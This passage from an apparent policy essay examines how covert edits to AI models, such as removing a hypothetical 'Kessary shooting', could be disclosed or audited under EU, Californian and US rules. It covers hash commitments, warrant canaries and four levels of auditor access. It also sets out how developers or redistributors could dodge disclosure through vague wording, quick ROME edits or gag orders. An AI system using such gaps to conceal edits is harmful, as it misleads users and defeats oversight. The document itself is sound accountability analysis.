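Published system prompts come closer to a change record. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its Claude apps, so readers can compare versions. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts only after the 2025 incidents, so users had to find the instruction about Musk and Trump themselves. Many companies that build chatbots on someone else's model keep their prompts private. Published prompts also don't show edits to the weights.

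OpenAI and Anthropic also report how often governments demand information about their users, but those totals would not include a request to change what a model says about Kessary. Google's reports on government requests to remove content from services such as Search and YouTube are a better precedent because they break the requests down by country and reason.

For open-weight models, Youssef and colleagues propose that sharing platforms offer an "Edit Declaration Badge". Publishers would earn it by declaring which editing methods they used and which facts they changed, and platforms would feature badged models prominently in their collections. The scheme is voluntary because checking every model would be impractical. A redistributor could therefore declare a harmless update about a new prime minister, leave out Kessary and still get the badge. The badge would be more useful if nearly all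 honest publishers had one, because people could then be wary of models without it. Youssef and colleagues also want someone to verify that a published model results from the training its publisher describes, which would catch the redistributor's omission.

### European and Californian law

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists what it must contain, including the training methods and key design choices, with the reasons for them. For models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, the annex's second section also lists "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

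On a strict reading of the annex, a developer that trained such a model to blame a fire for the deaths at Kessary would have to describe that training. But the annex covers methods and choices and does not require a list of affected subjects, so a sentence about "fine-tuning for factual accuracy" might satisfy it. Developers give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, not to the public.

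The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for the summary of training content that the public gets. The summary does little to show what a developer excluded. If the developer removed every report of the Kessary shooting before training, the summary could be accurate without revealing the removal.

Companies that sign the voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* promise to update their documentation when a model changes and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. An investigator could compare the versions years later and ask why a description of data filtering had changed. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it conducts some of these proceedings.

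A redistributor can largely avoid these duties. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies another company's model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and a ROME edit, which takes a few seconds, uses far less than that.

The fifth paragraph of Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs. Youssef and colleagues cite it as a rare law that recognises the risk of someone maliciously altering a model. It doesn't cover a developer that edits its own model, or a government whose order the developer carries out. The article also doesn't require developers to report every change publicly. It doesn't apply yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August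 2028 for others. When it does, it will cover a system that grades school exams but usually not a chatbot that answers questions about history.

Youssef and colleagues also suggest that developers could train models to break down when someone edits them without a private key. This technical safeguard has the same limitation, because it would stop a redistributor but not the developer, who would hold the key.

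California's training-data law, AB 2013, comes fairly close to covering the Kessary case. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified it and for what purpose. A developer that filtered out Kessary would arguably have to mention the filtering, but it might be enough to say "we removed low-quality and unsuitable documents." The law also covers retraining and other substantial modifications if they materially change what the system does, but changing one answer probably wouldn't count.

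California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and a report on each new frontier model. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people. The state's AI Transparency Act deals with identifying AI-generated images, video and audio. Neither law requires a developer to report that it has removed a historical fact from a model. The original text of a New York State Senate bill on frontier models also focuses on large-scale harm, defining critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

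A broader bill in the US Congress, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set rules for informing the public about the training data and algorithms behind large models. Whether it would reveal a removal like Kessary would depend on how much detail the commission required.

### The American neutrality rules

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), comes closest of any US rule to prohibiting covert political edits, but it applies only to models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users want facts, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this second requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and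 agencies are to avoid demanding the weights where practicable.

The White House budget director issued detailed guidance that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a system card, guides for users, and a way to report biased answers. A vendor could supply all four without mentioning Kessary.

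An agency that wants more assurance can also request information about:

- any steps in training that affect how factual the answers are
- the system prompt and the kinds of output that filters block
- training that took place abroad
- changes made to comply with regulations of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government"

If a foreign regulation required the Kessary edit, an honest vendor would have to disclose it in response to the last item. An informal telephone call from a foreign ministry might not count as a regulation, and a request from Washington certainly falls outside that item. The first item is broad enough to cover the edit no matter who wanted it. The vendor gives its answers to the agency, and the guidance does not require the agency to publish them.

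The guidance does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the two principles to its own purchases.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has written a standard contract clause on AI. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June 2026 draft, which would have made contractors "ensure" that a model was unbiased and named the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts as ways of introducing bias. The draft also required notice of any change made to comply with non-federal rules. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts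 of it, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan judgements. Instead, contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to notify the government of a material change that materially increases bias or makes the outputs less truthful. A contractor could argue that one false answer about a port in 1974 is not material. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause covers models the government is acquiring, not those a contractor uses only on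 its internal systems.

#### Exposing bias or inviting pressure

The administration defends these rules by arguing that people can't trust a model if its maker has hidden a political agenda in it. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes the guidance as requiring vendors to measure and disclose political bias. One of the order's examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in images. Those images distorted history because of choices the developer hadn't explained to users. A company that would rather not publish its system prompt may publish it to win a federal contract.

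The main worry is that the government decides what counts as ideology. The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology and counts the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. A vendor might worry that it would lose a contract if its model accurately described the lasting effects of segregation. The safest course would be to train the model to say little about the subject. Nobody in government would have ordered that change, and the vendor would have no reason to announce it. A Brookings article questions what being free of such "dogmas" means in practice.

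The government can also put strong pressure on vendors. Under the GSA clause, it can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor may owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places the clause's first draft just after the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic, when it told agencies to stop using the company's models. That dispute was about military uses, not answers to political questions, but other vendors could see that they might lose government business over a disagreement.

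The disclosure rules are easier to defend than the neutrality rules, because an agency can check whether a vendor has handed over its system prompt without deciding what a neutral account of segregation would be. The America.gov chatbot shows why truthfulness is hard to enforce. The order's first principle is a good reason for a government chatbot to state who won the 2020 election, but the officials who enforce the principle work for a president who denies the result.

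Under the June draft, the government could keep its test questions secret until it used a failed test against a contractor. Secrecy makes sense before the test, since a vendor could otherwise train its model to pass. Publishing the questions afterwards would let outsiders judge whether the government had tested for accuracy or for agreement with its views.

Critics have also called the rules too weak. An analysis in Lawfare objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get a "free pass". The complaint about existing contracts is somewhat overstated, because Vought's guidance requires agencies to add the new terms, where practicable, before they extend a contract. The complaint about self-evaluation is more serious, because a vendor that chooses its own questions can easily avoid asking about Kessary.

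### When the list itself does harm

A public record of removals can defeat their purpose. An entry that named a man and his old conviction would publicise what the removal was meant to hide. A list of the biology papers a developer removed for safety would show someone trying to make a weapon which papers to read. *Deep Ignorance* withheld its filtered data for a similar reason.

This is a convincing reason not to publish complete forget sets, but a much weaker reason to keep their subjects secret. An attacker learns nothing new from the phrase "methods of making viruses more contagious", and the name of a massacre is not private information. Naming a subject usually reveals a secret only when the subject concerns a private person.

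Developers could therefore publish totals by category. A company might report that it removed 1,840 items for private individuals and 12 to prevent the spread of weapons knowledge, and changed 3 accounts of historical events after government requests. This protects the individuals, but the developer could file Kessary under "misinformation", where nobody would notice it. A stricter rule would allow totals only for private people and hazardous details, and require a separate entry for each public event and each official's conduct in office. Developers and auditors would still disagree about some cases, such as a minister convicted of fraud before entering politics.

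An auditor could check the categories by reading a list that is withheld from the public. At three minutes an entry, 2,000 entries would take 100 hours, a small expense for a large developer. A leak is the greater concern, so the auditor should read the list on the developer's premises and take away only the findings.

A developer can also prove later that it didn't rewrite the list. On the day of each change, it publishes

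c = H(entry, r),

where H is a hash function and r is a long random number that the developer keeps secret. Without r, someone could guess the entry "Kessary shooting", compute its hash and see whether it matched. With r included, c reveals nothing useful until the developer discloses both the entry and r, perhaps after ten years or when a court orders it to. Because each entry has its own r, the developer can open the one about Kessary without exposing the man with the conviction.

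These three methods work well together, but all of them depend on the developer making an entry. One remedy is to require an entry for every deployed checkpoint. If attestation or a similar proof identifies the running checkpoint and no entry matches it, the auditor knows that an entry is missing. To catch a false entry, the auditor would still have to compare it with the company's other records.

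### Orders to keep quiet

A government could order a company to edit a model and forbid it to mention the edit. Such secrecy has precedents in surveillance. The American government uses national security letters to demand customer records, and it can prohibit a company from revealing that it received one. The law allows the company to publish only rough totals, such as "0 to 499", which could mean none or several hundred.

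Some companies publish a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it when they receive one. A developer could similarly state every month that no government has made it change its model's account of any event. Once the statement has stopped, it can't reveal a second order. Withdrawing it may also be illegal, and a government could compel the company to keep publishing it after it has become false.

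A developer that has already promised an entry for every checkpoint will find it harder to hide an edit. It could publish an entry marked "details withheld by law", unless the order forbids that too. It could also publish a hash of the full entry and reveal the entry after the order expires. With either, outsiders would at least know which two versions to compare. An auditor in the same country may be under the same order, which is a good reason to have a second auditor abroad.

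### Four levels of access

Barez and colleagues consider audits with varying levels of access an essential part of unlearning. The level of access determines which covert edits an auditor could find.

| Access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Refusals, stock answers, and false statements about subjects on the auditor's list | Subjects nobody thought to ask about, and the reason for an error |
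| Outputs and earlier versions | An answer about Kessary that changed between releases | A fact that was missing from the first version |
| Weights | Strong edits to single facts, and knowledge the model still has but withholds | Training on thousands of false documents, or filtering before pre-training |
| Training records and interviews | Filter lists, false documents, forget sets, and who requested them | Changes that staff made without a record and agreed to conceal |

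Only the last level gives an auditor much evidence of motive. The Oversight Board, for example, couldn't establish why models were more reluctant to criticise some governments than others. With the companies' records, it could have looked for a rule protecting the king of Thailand. If it had found none, and the engineers knew of none, it would have been much more likely that the reluctance was an accidental effect of safety training.

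With the developer's records, an auditor can also find a removal that leaves no trace in the weights. Suppose a developer's original data contains 400 documents about the Kessary shooting, and its filters normally discard 10% of documents about strikes. About 40 should be missing from the final training data. If all 400 are gone, the auditor can look up which filter discarded them, who wrote it and when. This is possible only if the developer kept the unfiltered data, or at least a log of what the filters discarded.

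An auditor with access to both the weights and the records can use each to correct the other. A developer might log an edit as an update about a new prime minister, but comparing the checkpoints from before and after the edit could show that the model's account of Kessary also changed. If a comparison turns up thousands of changed answers, the log can help the auditor find the few that someone changed deliberately.

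Interviews are most useful for finding orders that nobody wrote down. An auditor could ask the engineers separately whether anyone had told them to change what the model says about a particular event or person. Engineers who answer honestly need protection. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, but an engineer who reported the Kessary edit would probably have to rely on another law.

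### Who pays and who chooses

Some developers already let outside organisations, including the British government's AI Security Institute, test their models before release. The developer usually decides whom to admit, how long they have and what they can see. Auditors who want access to later models therefore have a reason not to embarrass the developer. The tests concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice provides for outside evaluators of the most capable models, and it lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as the risks to assess. A covert edit might count as manipulation if it misled a whole population, but the code has no separate category for censorship.

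Funding from an interested company doesn't always stop an auditor from criticizing it. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* that Meta funds the Oversight Board, yet the board's report on uneven refusals included Meta's own model. The board didn't need Meta's permission because it used outputs that anyone can buy, but an auditor who needs training records does need the developer's permission.

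Under a better arrangement, all large developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign auditors and replace them every few years. The auditors would also need the right to publish their findings, except the sealed entries, without the developer's approval. Banks and listed companies already pay for compulsory audits, though they often choose their own auditors.

More proposals for compulsory checks appeared in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. The same month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web. Both proposals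 address dangerous systems and serious incidents, not political edits.

Evaluators inside a laboratory would still be well placed to find such edits, since they could see the records and talk to the staff. They would need a mandate to read the change record and compare it with the checkpoints. But if the government appoints the evaluators and can also block a model, an official could use a safety review to complain about the model's account of an election. Separate bodies should therefore hold the power to inspect political changes and the power to stop a release.

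No domestic auditing arrangement works well when the state is the censor. China's regulator already audits chatbots to check that they give the approved answers. If a company there had been ordered to remove information about the 4 June 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown from its model, an auditor with full access to the records would find the order and report that the company had complied.

Outsiders then have to rely on people beyond that state's control. Foreign auditors can question the chatbot if they can reach it, and can inspect the weights if the company publishes them. If the company also sells abroad, other governments can make disclosure a condition of access to their markets. The American guidance already allows agencies to request a list of changes made for foreign regulators. If the EU did the same, a company operating in both the US and the EU would have to tell each about changes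 made for the other. Each would have a motive to publicise the other's censorship, but neither could force disclosure from a company that never enters its market.
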